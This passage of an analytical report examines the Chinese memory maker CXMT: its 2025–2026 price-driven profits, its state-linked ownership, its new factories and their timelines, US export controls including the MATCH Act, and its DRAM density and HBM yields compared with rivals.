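Prices had also risen 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and 68% in the fourth, according to Wang and colleagues. Together with the 57% rise in early 2026, that made CXMT's average price about 4.3 times its mid-2025 level. At the mid-2025 price, the memory CXMT sold in the first quarter of 2026 would have brought in about 11.8 billion yuan instead of 50.8 billion. That is barely more than the chips cost to make, before research and administration, so nearly all of CXMT's profit that quarter depended on the price rise.

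However, volume also grew, and over 2025 as a whole it grew more than price. CXMT reported in its July listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), that the unit price of its main DRAM products rose by 33.69% in 2025. Revenue grew by 156%, so CXMT must have sold roughly 90% more memory than in 2024. Omdia had forecast that CXMT would process 68% more wafers. If that was about right, the rest of the increase in volume probably came from better yields and newer nodes.

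CXMT warned investors that prices could not keep rising so steeply and that the growth of early 2026 might not last. It cited Omdia figures showing that DRAM sold for between $1.78 and $7.89 a gigabyte from 2015 to 2025. Counterpoint's average of about $15 for the third quarter of 2026 is nearly twice the top of that range, though the two firms may not measure prices in the same way. CXMT expects the shortage to continue through the second half of 2026, according to Reuters (2026). It warned that in later years AI demand could fall short of expectations just as the larger makers open new factories, which would turn the shortage into a glut.

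Even CXMT has struggled to predict its finances a few months ahead. In December 2025 it forecast a loss attributable to shareholders of 0.6–1.6 billion yuan for 2025, but the result was a profit of 1.87 billion. In May 2026 it forecast a first-half profit of 50–57 billion, as 王 reported, and then earned 77.6 billion. Its accounts from this period can show that it is able to pay for new factories in 2026 and 2027, but they are a poor guide to what it will earn once those factories are running.

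### Who owns CXMT

CXMT says it has no controlling shareholder. These were its largest shareholders just before and after the listing, not counting the optional extra shares.

| Shareholder | Before | After | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qinghui Jidian | 21.67% | 19.50% | Partnership managed by a company that CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, controls |
| Changxin Jicheng | 11.71% | 10.54% | State company in Hefei |
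| National Integrated Circuit Fund, Phase II | 8.73% | 7.86% | National state investment fund |
| Hefei Jixin | 8.37% | 7.53% | Holding vehicle for employees' shares |
| Anhui Investment Group | 7.91% | 7.12% | Provincial state investor |
| Alibaba Cloud | 3.85% | 3.47% | Private company and CXMT customer |

The three large state investors own about 26% of CXMT directly after the listing. According to CXMT, Changxin Jicheng also has a 48.9% interest in Qinghui Jidian. Including that interest brings the state's economic stake to about 35%, and smaller state investors would add a little more.

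The state has more influence on the board than these percentages suggest. Four of the eleven directors are independent. Of the other seven, the national fund chose two, and Changxin Jicheng and Anhui Investment Group chose one each. CXMT formally claims that no single shareholder can choose most of the board, which is true because the four state nominees represent the city, the province and the national fund. But those three would be hard to outvote if they agreed. Wang and colleagues think the structure is designed to manage how export-control officials and foreign investors see the company. The large state shareholders can't sell for 36 months after the listing, so they will keep their stakes throughout 2028.

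State investors also own stakes in two of CXMT's subsidiaries. CXMT owns only 30.68% of Changxin Xinqiao and 31.72% of Changxin Jidian, which run factories in Hefei and Beijing. It controls 73.01% and 75.32% of their votes because other investors, including state investment companies from the two cities, have agreed to vote with it. CXMT warns that its control could be at risk if these agreements break down.

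Under accounting rules, a company that controls a subsidiary includes all of the subsidiary's revenue and profit in the group's accounts, then deducts the other owners' share of the profit. If Changxin Xinqiao earns 100 yuan, the group reports 100 yuan of profit, but only about 31 yuan belongs to CXMT's shareholders. In 2025 the group earned 7.14 billion yuan, of which 74% belonged to the other owners. Wang and colleagues concluded that the group's profit is about four times what public shareholders will get.

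That ratio changed in the first half of 2026. The net margins that TrendForce reports imply a group profit of about 107 billion yuan for the period, of which 77.6 billion, or 72%, was attributable to CXMT's shareholders. This is likely in part because the parent company bears many of the group's overheads, such as the 6 billion yuan that employee share awards cost in 2025. Those overheads used up most of the parent's part of the profit when the group's profit was small, but very little of it once the profit was large. The 2026 figures also imply that well over half the group's profit now comes from businesses in which CXMT owns more than a third.

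CXMT's partners put up more than two-thirds of the equity for the two subsidiaries, which helped the company expand quickly and build far more capacity than it could have afforded alone. In return, the partners take more than two-thirds of what the subsidiaries earn.

### Profit and national policy

CXMT's state shareholders have reasons to want more than dividends. In the draft prospectus, CXMT presented the listing as a way to protect China's information and industrial security and to help Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials. It plans to use some of the proceeds to test domestic machines. A company that cared only about profit might do less of this, although export controls also give CXMT a commercial reason to do it.

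CXMT's commercial interests and China's policy goals mostly align on standard DRAM. China imports much of its memory, CXMT earns very high margins selling it, and CXMT's state shareholders benefit from both the supply and the profit. Some potential customers also own shares. The phone maker Transsion, the telecoms company ZTE and the carmakers NIO and Chery each bought 158 million yuan of stock in the July sale.

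CXMT's commercial interests could conflict with the government's aims over HBM, since DDR5 is more profitable. If HBM sells at the same price per bit, Nomura's revenue estimate implies that CXMT would lose at least $14,000 in sales for each wafer it moves to HBM. Moving 10,000 wafers a month would reduce sales by about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly 3% of revenue at the second-quarter rate. CXMT's low HBM yields would increase that loss, while a higher HBM price would reduce it. In either case, CXMT is profitable enough to absorb the loss easily if the government asked it to make more HBM, which would leave less of its new capacity for phone and PC makers.

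## New factories, chipmaking tools and export controls

CXMT can afford to expand, but a new factory takes more than two years to go from an empty site to good output. It also needs lithography machines, which American lawmakers are trying to make harder for China to buy. CXMT's new sites in Shanghai and Hefei could both add to the memory supply by the end of 2028, but a further site in Beijing almost certainly can't.

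### The sites

CXMT runs two factories in Hefei and one in Yizhuang, a district southeast of central Beijing. Two unnamed sources put the capacity of each factory at about 100,000 wafers a month in The Standard's *CXMT plans second chip plant in Beijing*, a Reuters story from August 2026. Another source said the plants were already running at full capacity in Nikkei Asia's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch*, published before CXMT's listing. If CXMT reaches 350,000 wafers a month at the end of December, as most analysts expect, the increase will have come mainly from extra machines in Hefei and Beijing, because it has no idle lines there and Shanghai isn't due to produce anything until 2027.

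CXMT's largest project is in Shanghai. Nikkei Asia's sources said CXMT planned to install equipment there from around the second half of 2026 and start production in 2027. The plants will make DRAM for servers, computers, cars and other electronics, and CXMT is also expanding its HBM lines in the city. The sources expected Shanghai's total capacity to be two or three times that of Hefei. If they meant Hefei's two working factories, Shanghai's would be 400,000 to 600,000 wafers a month. Wang and colleagues' estimate of more than 400,000 for the finished site is at the low end of that range.

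Those figures are hard to reconcile with the best-known number for CXMT's expansion. Reuters reported on 24 July 2026 that CXMT was building plants in Shanghai and Hefei and was in talks with local authorities elsewhere about a third. Its sources said the projects would more than double capacity, to over 600,000 wafers a month. That is an increase of only a little over 300,000 across all three sites. Reuters reported in April that the flash-memory maker YMTC was building three plants of 100,000 wafers a month each, and three CXMT plants of that size would account for the whole increase. Reuters's sources were probably counting only the first stage of the Shanghai site, while Nikkei Asia's were counting every stage.

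Much less is known about the new Hefei factory. Reuters's sources said it was under construction and that new plants could come online as soon as 2027, but gave neither its size nor a date for installing tools. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to finish an expansion in Hefei in 2027. This may be the same project, and if so, a forecast that included both would count some machines twice.

The second Beijing factory would also be in Yizhuang. It is probably the third project in the July report, and Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* counts it as CXMT's sixth factory. In August CXMT was still in early talks about financing, and sources didn't know the planned capacity or cost. They said CXMT wanted at least 60 million yuan ($8.9 million) from the body that runs the development zone. Unless that figure is a mistake, it would pay for less than 0.1% of a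 leading-edge DRAM factory, which usually costs more than $10 billion.

| Site | Latest status | Capacity, wafers per month | Tools go in | First output | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei, two factories | Working | About 200,000 together | Already installed | Already producing | CXMT confirms the factories; unnamed sources give the size |
| Beijing, first factory | Working | About 100,000 | Already installed | Already producing | Same |
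| Shanghai | Under construction in July 2026 | Two to three times Hefei's when complete | From about the second half of 2026 | 2027 | Unnamed sources; Wang and colleagues also track the construction |
| Hefei, new factory | Under construction in July 2026 | Not known | Not known | 2027 at the earliest | Unnamed sources |
| Beijing, second factory | Early financing talks in August 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Unnamed sources |

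Reuters gave no date for CXMT to reach 600,000 wafers a month. One of its sources said that CXMT would overtake Micron by 2030 if all went to plan, but depending on how fast Micron grows, that could happen well before CXMT finishes all three projects. Micron is aiming for only about 375,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

### From an empty site to full output

A chip factory reaches full capacity some time after the building is finished. The times below are approximate, and some steps overlap.

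| Step | What happens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Contractors put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, with its filtered air, pure water, gases and power | 12 months |
| First tools | Suppliers deliver the machines, connect them and adjust them until they work together | 7 months or more |
| Early production | The factory runs wafers, finds defects and corrects the process until enough chips work | 9–12 months |
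| Filling the building | The company installs further batches of machines and repeats the adjustments | A year or more, partly alongside early production |

The 12-month figure for constructing the building comes from Citrini, which considers CXMT unusually fast. YMTC's latest factory gives a rough idea of how long the second step takes. A source in Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* said that YMTC had finished constructing the factory by May 2026, and Nikkei Asia reported that production would start in 2027, which leaves a gap of at least seven months. CRN Asia estimates that early production takes nine to twelve months.

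The first three steps add up to 28–31 months. CXMT plans similar timelines for two other buildings in Hefei. In September it announced a research base for 300-millimetre memory wafers, which will take 30 months to build, and a plant for testing wafers and assembling memory modules, which will take 37, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities*. Neither is a production factory, and the schedules may include equipment as well as construction. Even so, they make it doubtful that CXMT can complete any large site in a year.

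If the second Beijing factory broke ground in December 2026, it would reach a meaningful yield between April and July 2029. Some machines might be running before the end of 2028, and an analyst could count them in CXMT's capacity, but the factory would have sold hardly any memory by then.

How much the Shanghai site can supply in 2028 depends heavily on when in 2027 production begins. A line that starts in January should reach a meaningful yield between October 2027 and January 2028, in time to supply the market for nearly all of 2028. A line that starts in December 2027 won't reach that yield until September 2028 at the earliest, and its chips will reach buyers a few months later. Both lines would fit Nikkei Asia's description of a site that starts production in 2027, and both could count fully towards capacity at the end of 2028.

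Without the second Beijing factory, the projects in Reuters's total would bring CXMT to around 500,000 wafers a month, assuming that each new plant has a capacity of 100,000. Wang and colleagues forecast the same number for the end of 2028, but their forecast includes more growth at the existing sites, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that CXMT could reach 500,000 with projects it has already started. To reach 600,000 by then, CXMT would need to fill more of the Shanghai site early or expand its older factories further than most analysts expect.

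CXMT could also run short of chip-testing capacity. It told investors that outside testing companies might not have enough, and that its own might fall short as it processes more wafers. The new testing plant is supposed to solve this, but its 37-month schedule began in late September 2026 and would end in October 2029. Until then, CXMT will have to rely on its existing equipment, smaller additions and outside companies, which are already short of capacity.

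Staffing may also slow CXMT's expansion. Tom's Hardware estimates that going from three factories to six or more would take thousands of experienced engineers. It notes that new plants next to existing ones can share their staff and knowledge. Such sharing is easier for CXMT in Hefei and Beijing than in Shanghai, where it plans the most growth.

### What CXMT can still buy

A DRAM factory uses many kinds of machines, chiefly for lithography, etching, deposition (adding thin layers of material) and inspection. Buying more of one kind can't make up for lacking another.

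American rules depend partly on what the buyer's factory makes, so a company may be free to sell an etching machine to a factory making older DRAM but need a licence to sell the same machine to one making newer DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* describes the rules as limiting the sale of tools for DRAM processes below 18 nanometres and also covering packaging technology for HBM. The 18 nanometres originally referred to half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's repeating pattern. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department changed its definition of advanced DRAM to use physical measurements instead, such as a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, but "18nm-class" is still a common shorthand for the limit.

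TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) describes CXMT's steady transition to G4, a newer node that analysts generally class as a 16-nanometre process. As CXMT makes more wafers on G4, more of its production falls on the restricted side of the export-control limit. CXMT has been able to make this transition partly because non-American toolmakers don't face exactly the same rules as American ones.

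| Equipment | Can CXMT buy it? |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography scanners from the Dutch company ASML | No. The Dutch government has withheld export licences for China since 2019 |
| ASML's immersion DUV scanners, an older type | Yes, if the Dutch government permits the sale |
| American tools for factories making older DRAM | Generally yes |
| American tools for factories making 18nm-class DRAM or newer | No, unless the US government grants a licence |
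| Japanese and European tools for those same factories | Often yes, subject to the suppliers' own governments |
| Chinese tools | Yes, but local suppliers have no proven immersion scanner |

According to Reuters, CXMT relies on ASML's DUV machines. The most capable DUV machines, immersion scanners, put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines than scanners that work through air. CXMT's competitors use EUV for some layers of their newest DRAM, but CXMT has to use DUV, which affects how much memory it gets from each wafer.

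Even without new restrictions, CXMT can't buy as many scanners as it likes. ASML can build only a limited number, and Tom's Hardware points out that other memory makers want them too. China is still an important market for ASML, which has told investors it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from there, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

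The US government could also restrict CXMT specifically by adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that limits what American suppliers may sell to a company. YMTC has been on the list since 2022. Reuters reported that a committee of government agencies approved adding CXMT in 2025, but officials have held off. The Trump administration is divided. Apple, which says it needs Chinese memory, has asked for assurances that CXMT will stay off the list, while Micron has pushed Congress for tighter restrictions on its Chinese rivals. The Pentagon separately classifies CXMT as a Chinese military company. CXMT disputes that classification, which hasn't stopped it from buying chipmaking tools.

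According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Commerce Department updated its chip controls every year from October 2022 to December 2024 but has made no substantive update since. In April 2026, members of Congress tried to tighten the controls through legislation instead.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in full the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, aims to make other countries' controls match those of the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned the export of DUV lithography systems to all of China, restricted five Chinese chip companies by law, and given allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls.

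If they didn't, Washington would extend its foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control some goods made abroad with American technology. ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, but they contain American technology, so an extended rule could block a sale that the Dutch government had approved.

Lawmakers later narrowed the bill after industry objected. According to the news report *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, the revised version would still stop foreign companies from selling equipment to CXMT, YMTC and the chipmaker SMIC for any factory that Washington bars from using American tools. This would close the gap that now lets CXMT equip such factories with foreign machines. AllMind AI's *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking*, an automated summary, also lists a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV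 scanners. If the final law includes this restriction, CXMT couldn't avoid it by having the scanners delivered to a factory that makes older DRAM.

The revised bill also requires a licence to service equipment in restricted factories, but officials would no longer have to refuse applications by default. The requirement could affect CXMT's existing production, because scanners need spare parts, software and regular adjustment, and output may fall over time without the supplier's engineers. A ban on new machines would slow CXMT's expansion in Shanghai and Hefei but leave its existing lines running.

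The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, shows that by mid-July senators were preparing to include it in a package of amendments. American Compass called the Senate version stronger than the House committee's.

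In early December the bill seemed close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. The version Faisal described kept the 150 days for allied governments and the softer rule on servicing. The two other bills in the package mainly concern AI processors and would have little direct effect on CXMT.

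On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might leave the MATCH Act's equipment restrictions until 2027. The bill was not law at that point, and CXMT could still buy scanners under the existing rules. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

If the president signed the law just before Christmas, the 150-day deadline for allied governments would fall in late May 2027. By then CXMT could have received many of the machines for the first stage of its Shanghai factory, if it began installing them in the second half of 2026 as planned. If Congress passed the law in June 2027 instead, the deadline would fall in November, and CXMT would have about six more months to import scanners. Other Chinese chipmakers would also be trying to buy them before the deadline, so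 CXMT might still get fewer than it wanted.

In either case, the restrictions would probably reduce CXMT's growth more in 2028 than in 2027, because they would mostly affect later batches of machines. Nomura assumes roughly the same in its sanctions scenario, which removes two Shanghai phases.

### How far Chinese tools can replace imports

Chinese companies already supply many of the machines other than scanners. Naura Technology, which has a base in Yizhuang near CXMT's Beijing factory, makes etching and deposition equipment. Another toolmaker, AMEC, plans a second phase of its plant in Lingang, Shanghai, to make etching, deposition and inspection machines, according to Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* (2026). AMEC expected construction to start in the second half of 2026 and the finished plant to bring in about 3 billion yuan ($446 million)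 a year, which is less than 5% of the cost of one leading-edge DRAM factory. AMEC has other plants, but this one is unlikely to help CXMT much before the end of 2028.

YMTC shows that a memory maker can rely heavily on Chinese machines when it has to. It has replaced around half of its equipment with Chinese models since the United States put it on the Entity List, according to Reuters's sources. Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs* reports that the Chinese share is more than half in YMTC's newest factory. Three people told Nikkei Asia that YMTC had largely overcome the export controls by finding ways to use less advanced machines.

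CXMT will find this harder. Flash makers fit more memory on a wafer mainly by stacking more layers, which depends heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers are relatively strong. DRAM makers still rely on printing smaller cells. Ray Wang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that more restrictions on lithography would be the biggest challenge for Chinese memory makers, because China is further behind in scanners than in other tools. YMTC's success is good evidence that CXMT could replace many of its American machines, but it doesn't show that CXMT could do without ASML.

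In September, Li (2026) reported in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* that CXMT was speeding up its validation of Chinese-made tools. Validation means running test wafers through a machine to check that it is accurate and reliable enough for production. A tool that passes on an older node may fail on a newer one, so CXMT has to repeat much of this work as it moves its lines to G4 and later processes.

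The two Chinese companies closest to supplying immersion scanners are SMEE and SiCarrier. SiCarrier has close ties to Huawei, and its engineers had been helping to maintain equipment in CXMT's main research area in Hefei. In June 2026 CXMT ordered them to leave, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. SiCarrier's executives blamed a dispute between CXMT and Huawei, which had complained about rising memory prices. CXMT and SiCarrier still do business, but the engineers haven't been allowed back. This could slow the adaptation of a future SiCarrier scanner to CXMT's process, which would require the two companies' engineers to work closely together.

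Analysts disagree about how soon local scanners will make a difference. Citrini's forecast that lithography will stop limiting China's mature DRAM after 2028 depends on SMEE and SiCarrier, neither of which has yet delivered a commercial immersion scanner. Tom's Hardware doubts that either will make them in large numbers soon, and that view currently has more support. Even after building a working machine, a toolmaker has to produce many copies that perform almost identically and service them in factories that run day and night.

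Chinese scanners are unlikely to add much memory in 2028, even if Citrini is right about the longer term. If SMEE delivered its first production machines in mid-2027 and CXMT took six months to install and validate them, wafer production could begin around the end of the year. Reaching a meaningful yield would take another nine to twelve months, so CXMT would have good chips from those lines only in the last few months of 2028. Machines that SiCarrier delivers in 2028 would contribute in 2029 or later. Nearly all the memory CXMT sells in 2028 will therefore come from lines using ASML scanners that it already owns or can import during 2027.

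## How much memory a CXMT wafer produces

CXMT gets only about two-thirds as much memory from a wafer as other DRAM makers do on average, mainly because its memory cells are larger. CXMT says its newest process fits at least 50% more chips on a wafer, so how quickly it converts its factories to that process could affect its 2028 memory output almost as much as how many wafers it adds.

### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

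CXMT doesn't publish how many bits it gets from a wafer, but the 2027 estimates from Wang and colleagues make it possible to work out a rough ratio. If CXMT has a bit share (b) of 12% and a year-end capacity share (c) of 17%, all other makers together have 88% of the bits and 83% of the capacity. CXMT's bits per wafer, relative to the average of the others, are therefore:

[b / (1 − b)] / [c / (1 − c)] = (0.12 / 0.88) / (0.17 / 0.83) ≈ 0.67

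Simply dividing 12 by 17 gives 0.71, but that compares CXMT with a world average that includes CXMT itself.

The formula slightly understates the ratio because CXMT is growing faster than its competitors in 2027, so its share of capacity is higher at the end of the year than on average. If the smallest makers don't grow, the wafer counts from Wang and colleagues imply an average share of about 16.5%, which raises the ratio to 0.69. Using capacity at the end of 2026 gives 0.72. This also allows for the months it takes to process wafers and bring new lines up to a good yield, but it probably overcorrects. Rounding matters about as much, since shares that round to 12% and 17% could produce any ratio from 0.61 to 0.72.

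The same calculation for 2025, using 9% of bits and 13% of capacity, gives 0.66. Wang and colleagues also give 11% for capacity that year, but 13% fits their wafer counts better. They seem to expect CXMT's competitors to improve about as fast as CXMT does.

CXMT is further behind the three larger makers in memory per wafer when only standard DRAM is compared, because they use a larger share of their wafers for HBM, which yields fewer bits. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that HBM will take about a third of those companies' wafers at the end of 2028. If it takes a quarter in 2027, and an HBM wafer yields a third as many bits as a standard one, their average wafer will hold 83% as much memory as their standard DRAM wafers. CXMT's average is closer to 92%, because it makes less HBM. Comparing only standard DRAM lowers the ratio of CXMT's memory per wafer to theirs from 0.67 to about 0.6.

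### How densely CXMT packs its chips

All these ratios come from one firm's model, but TechInsights, which takes chips apart and measures them, provides an independent check on density. The table uses measurements from Choe (2025), *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, except for the G5 row, which relies on CXMT's announcements. The spacing is the distance from one strip of transistors to the next.

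| Process | Spacing (nm) | Cell area (µm²) | Density (gigabits per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT G3 | 34.0 | 0.0025 | 0.179 |
| CXMT G4 | 29.8 | 0.0020 | 0.239 |
| CXMT G5 | 23.9 | Not disclosed | About 0.36, if CXMT's claim applies to DDR5 |
| Micron 1b | 24.0 | 0.00133 | 0.435 |
| SK Hynix 1b | 23.4 | 0.00125 | 0.431 |
| Samsung 1b | 23.5 | 0.00123 | 0.447 |

The larger makers call their recent nodes 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. CXMT's G4 node is similar to 1z, and the company was about three years behind in DDR5, according to TechInsights text reposted on SemiWiki. The G4 cell is just above the limit of 0.0019 square micrometres in the American export rules, so that particular limit may not restrict G4.

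The fairest comparison is between CXMT's G4 and SK Hynix's 1b, because Choe measured a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip from each. CXMT's chip covers 66.99 square millimetres and SK Hynix's covers 37.98. After allowing for partial chips at the edge, a 300-millimetre wafer fits about 970 CXMT chips or 1,750 SK Hynix chips. Each chip holds 2 gigabytes. If 85% of CXMT's chips work and 90% of SK Hynix's do, a CXMT wafer produces about 1,650 gigabytes and an SK Hynix wafer produces about 3,150.

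Most of this difference comes from the memory cells, which are 60% larger in CXMT's chip. The rest comes from the circuits that read, write and control them. Cells fill about 51% of CXMT's chip, compared with about 57% of SK Hynix's.

CXMT's density is closer to that of competitors' older chips. Tom's Hardware's *China-made DDR5 memory chips use less advanced chipmaking technology* describes a teardown in which an unofficial technician compared CXMT's chip with a Samsung DDR5 chip of 48.90 square millimetres, which would put CXMT's density at about 72% of Samsung's. The larger makers produce several generations at once, so their average density lies between that of this Samsung chip and that of the 1b chips Choe measured. CXMT's G4 therefore has between 55% and 72% of their average density, consistent with the 0.6 estimated for standard DRAM.

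### Printing fine lines without EUV

The strips of transistors in G5 are 23.9 nanometres apart. An immersion DUV scanner can't print lines much closer together than about 76 nanometres in one exposure, so CXMT has to divide a coarser pattern into a finer one, which it does with self-aligned quadruple patterning.

The scanner first prints lines about 96 nanometres apart, four times the final spacing. Another machine coats them with a thin film, and an etching machine removes the film everywhere except on the sides of each line. The factory then removes the original lines, leaving two strips of film in place of each one. Repeating the process turns the two into four. The factory etches this pattern into the silicon and uses further masks to cut the long lines into separate pieces. *CXMT "D램 시장 장기 성장 자신"⋯4F² 초미세화 기술 개발 박차* (황, 2026) describes this as a way of making finer circuits with existing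 lithography tools.

The extra steps take time and need more machines, so a factory of a given size and budget can process fewer wafers. They also add chances for error. A film that is slightly too thick shifts the lines on both sides of it, and the error can grow in the second round. If quadruple patterning added 20 steps and each ruined 0.5% of the chips, the factory would lose about 10% of its output.

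EUV can print some of these patterns in one exposure, but it isn't necessarily cheaper. Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost Comparison* notes that it needs heavy investment in equipment and can add to manufacturing costs. Multi-patterning relies more on etching and deposition machines, which Chinese suppliers can already make, although masks that cut or align the patterns still take up scanner time.

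DUV can work at this level. Wang and colleagues note that Micron made its 1a generation without EUV, as CXMT is now trying to do. They expect G5 to be harder to design and manufacture than G4, with lower yields and a more difficult ramp.

### What CXMT has said about G5

CXMT announced on 20 September 2026 that G5 had entered mass production. It told the state-run Global Times that the process produces at least 50% more chips per wafer than G4 and improves cost control (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*). The company also claimed that G5 could rival the most advanced processes in mass production (TechSpot, *China's CXMT just entered mass production of memory chips*).

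The 50% figure is plausible. If CXMT shrank the cell in both directions by the same percentage as the spacing between strips, the cell would be 36% smaller and about 55% more cells would fit in the same area. The spacing is also very close to that of the larger makers' 1b chips. But the cell's size also depends on other dimensions, which CXMT hasn't disclosed. Before the announcement, Wang and colleagues classed G5 with the older 1a generation.

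CXMT's claim counts every chip on the wafer, including those that don't work. Nordqvist (2026), in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*, notes that the company gave no yield, cost per usable chip or production volume. If 85% of G4 chips work, more than 57% of G5 chips must work for a G5 wafer to produce more usable memory than a G4 wafer. A new process can start with a lower yield than that, so some of the first G5 lines may have temporarily reduced CXMT's output.

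The first G5 products are 24-gigabit chips, which hold 50% more than the previous equivalents. At G5's estimated density, a 24-gigabit chip is about the same size as a 16-gigabit G4 chip, so a wafer holds about as many chips as before and about 50% more memory in total. CXMT calculated its 50% gain in chips per wafer for chips of equal capacity, using 8 gigabits as the baseline, so multiplying it by the gain in capacity per chip would count the same improvement twice.

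G5 has arrived on time. In early 2025, TechInsights expected CXMT to make G5 samples in the second half of 2026, according to DIGITIMES, and by September CXMT said its first two G5 products were in mass production. But so far CXMT is using the process mainly for LPDDR5X. CXMT told investors that DDR5 and LPDDR6 will follow, according to a record quoted in 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：基于4F²架构的第六代技术平台DRAM完成工程样片验证* (2026). Wang and colleagues expected G4 to make up most of CXMT's output in 2026.

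Morgan Stanley's forecast for CXMT seems to depend on a rapid changeover. The bank expects bit shipments to grow 40% a year from 2025 to 2028, with capacity reaching 500,000 wafers a month (Chen, 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). Three years of 40% growth would multiply shipments by 2.7. Average capacity will roughly double, from about 235,000 wafers a month to 460,000, so each wafer would have to produce about 40% more memory. CXMT could achieve that if it converted most of its lines to G5, or more easily if many of its wafers in 2025 were still on G3. A large move into HBM would make it much harder.

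Even if CXMT used G5 for all its DDR5, its density would be only about 83% of SK Hynix's 1b. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT's competitors are already producing a newer generation, 1c, in high volume, and it expects 1d within one or two years. Laila Khawaja, a research director at Gavekal Technologies, told Chen that the remaining technology gap is "hard to close".

### Yields and costs

The highest published figure for CXMT's DDR5 yield is 90%. TrendForce relayed it in August 2026 from Wccftech, which had taken it from the Chinese website MyDrivers. A TrendForce item from around the start of 2025 also drew on MyDrivers but gave 90% as the yield for DDR4, an older product. Other reports from that time put DDR5 at 80%. CXMT could well have improved its DDR5 yield from 80% to 90% in a year and a half, but it is also possible that a website attached the old DDR4 figure to DDR5. The August report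 also refers to a 17nm process, while TechInsights measured G4 at 16nm and found that CXMT had skipped 17nm.

Wang and colleagues think G4 yields have improved but suspect they are still below 85–90%, the usual range for a mature process of this kind. They infer this from CXMT's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025, which could also have come from low prices or the cost of new factories. Neither side has published test results, but the disagreement is fairly small. A factory with a 90% yield makes only about an eighth more memory than one with 80%, so yield can't explain most of CXMT's disadvantage in standard DRAM.

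Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit than its competitors'. The density of CXMT's chips suggests a larger gap. If wafer costs and yields were equal, a bit from its G4 chip would cost about 76% more than one from SK Hynix's 1b. CXMT's wafers may be cheaper because it has no EUV machines to pay for. The estimate may also compare CXMT with a mix of older and newer chips. Compared with the larger Samsung chip in the teardown, CXMT's cost per bit would be 39% higher, which is close to the estimate.

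G5 could remove much of this disadvantage. If a G5 wafer costs 20% more to process than a G4 wafer and produces 50% more chips at the same yield, each bit would cost 20% less. But if G5's yield is 60% and G4's is 85%, each bit would cost about 13% more on G5 than on G4. CXMT can afford that while prices are this high, but it would have less reason to convert its older lines quickly.

### Why HBM is harder

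CXMT's main problem with HBM is that so few of its finished products work. For an eight-layer stack of HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the DRAM chips pass testing and 70% of the assembled stacks work. The combined yield is:

0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245

CXMT gets only about a quarter of the HBM it would get if everything worked. Some is lost during stacking, when heat and pressure can crack or bend the thin chips and connections between layers can fail.

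Taller stacks are even harder to make. A 70% yield for eight layers means CXMT adds each layer successfully about 95.6% of the time. At the same rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the combined yield would fall to about 20%. The larger makers have similar difficulties with twelve-layer HBM4, according to Wang and colleagues, although they start with much better yields.

CXMT's HBM3 schedule has slipped repeatedly. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) blamed the delays on technical problems and requirements to use local suppliers. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later relayed a Korean report that CXMT had missed its first-half 2026 target and hadn't ordered the supplies needed for mass production. CXMT then seems to have turned to the newer HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that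 CXMT had begun making it in small quantities.

In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who said that as little as 20% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives Reuters' range as 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Popa also says that CXMT planned to start production within two months. The 20–30% range is close to Wang and colleagues' estimate, but the reports don't make clear whether it covers finished stacks or only the chips in them. If it covers only the chips, and 70% of the stacks work, the combined yield would be 14–21%.

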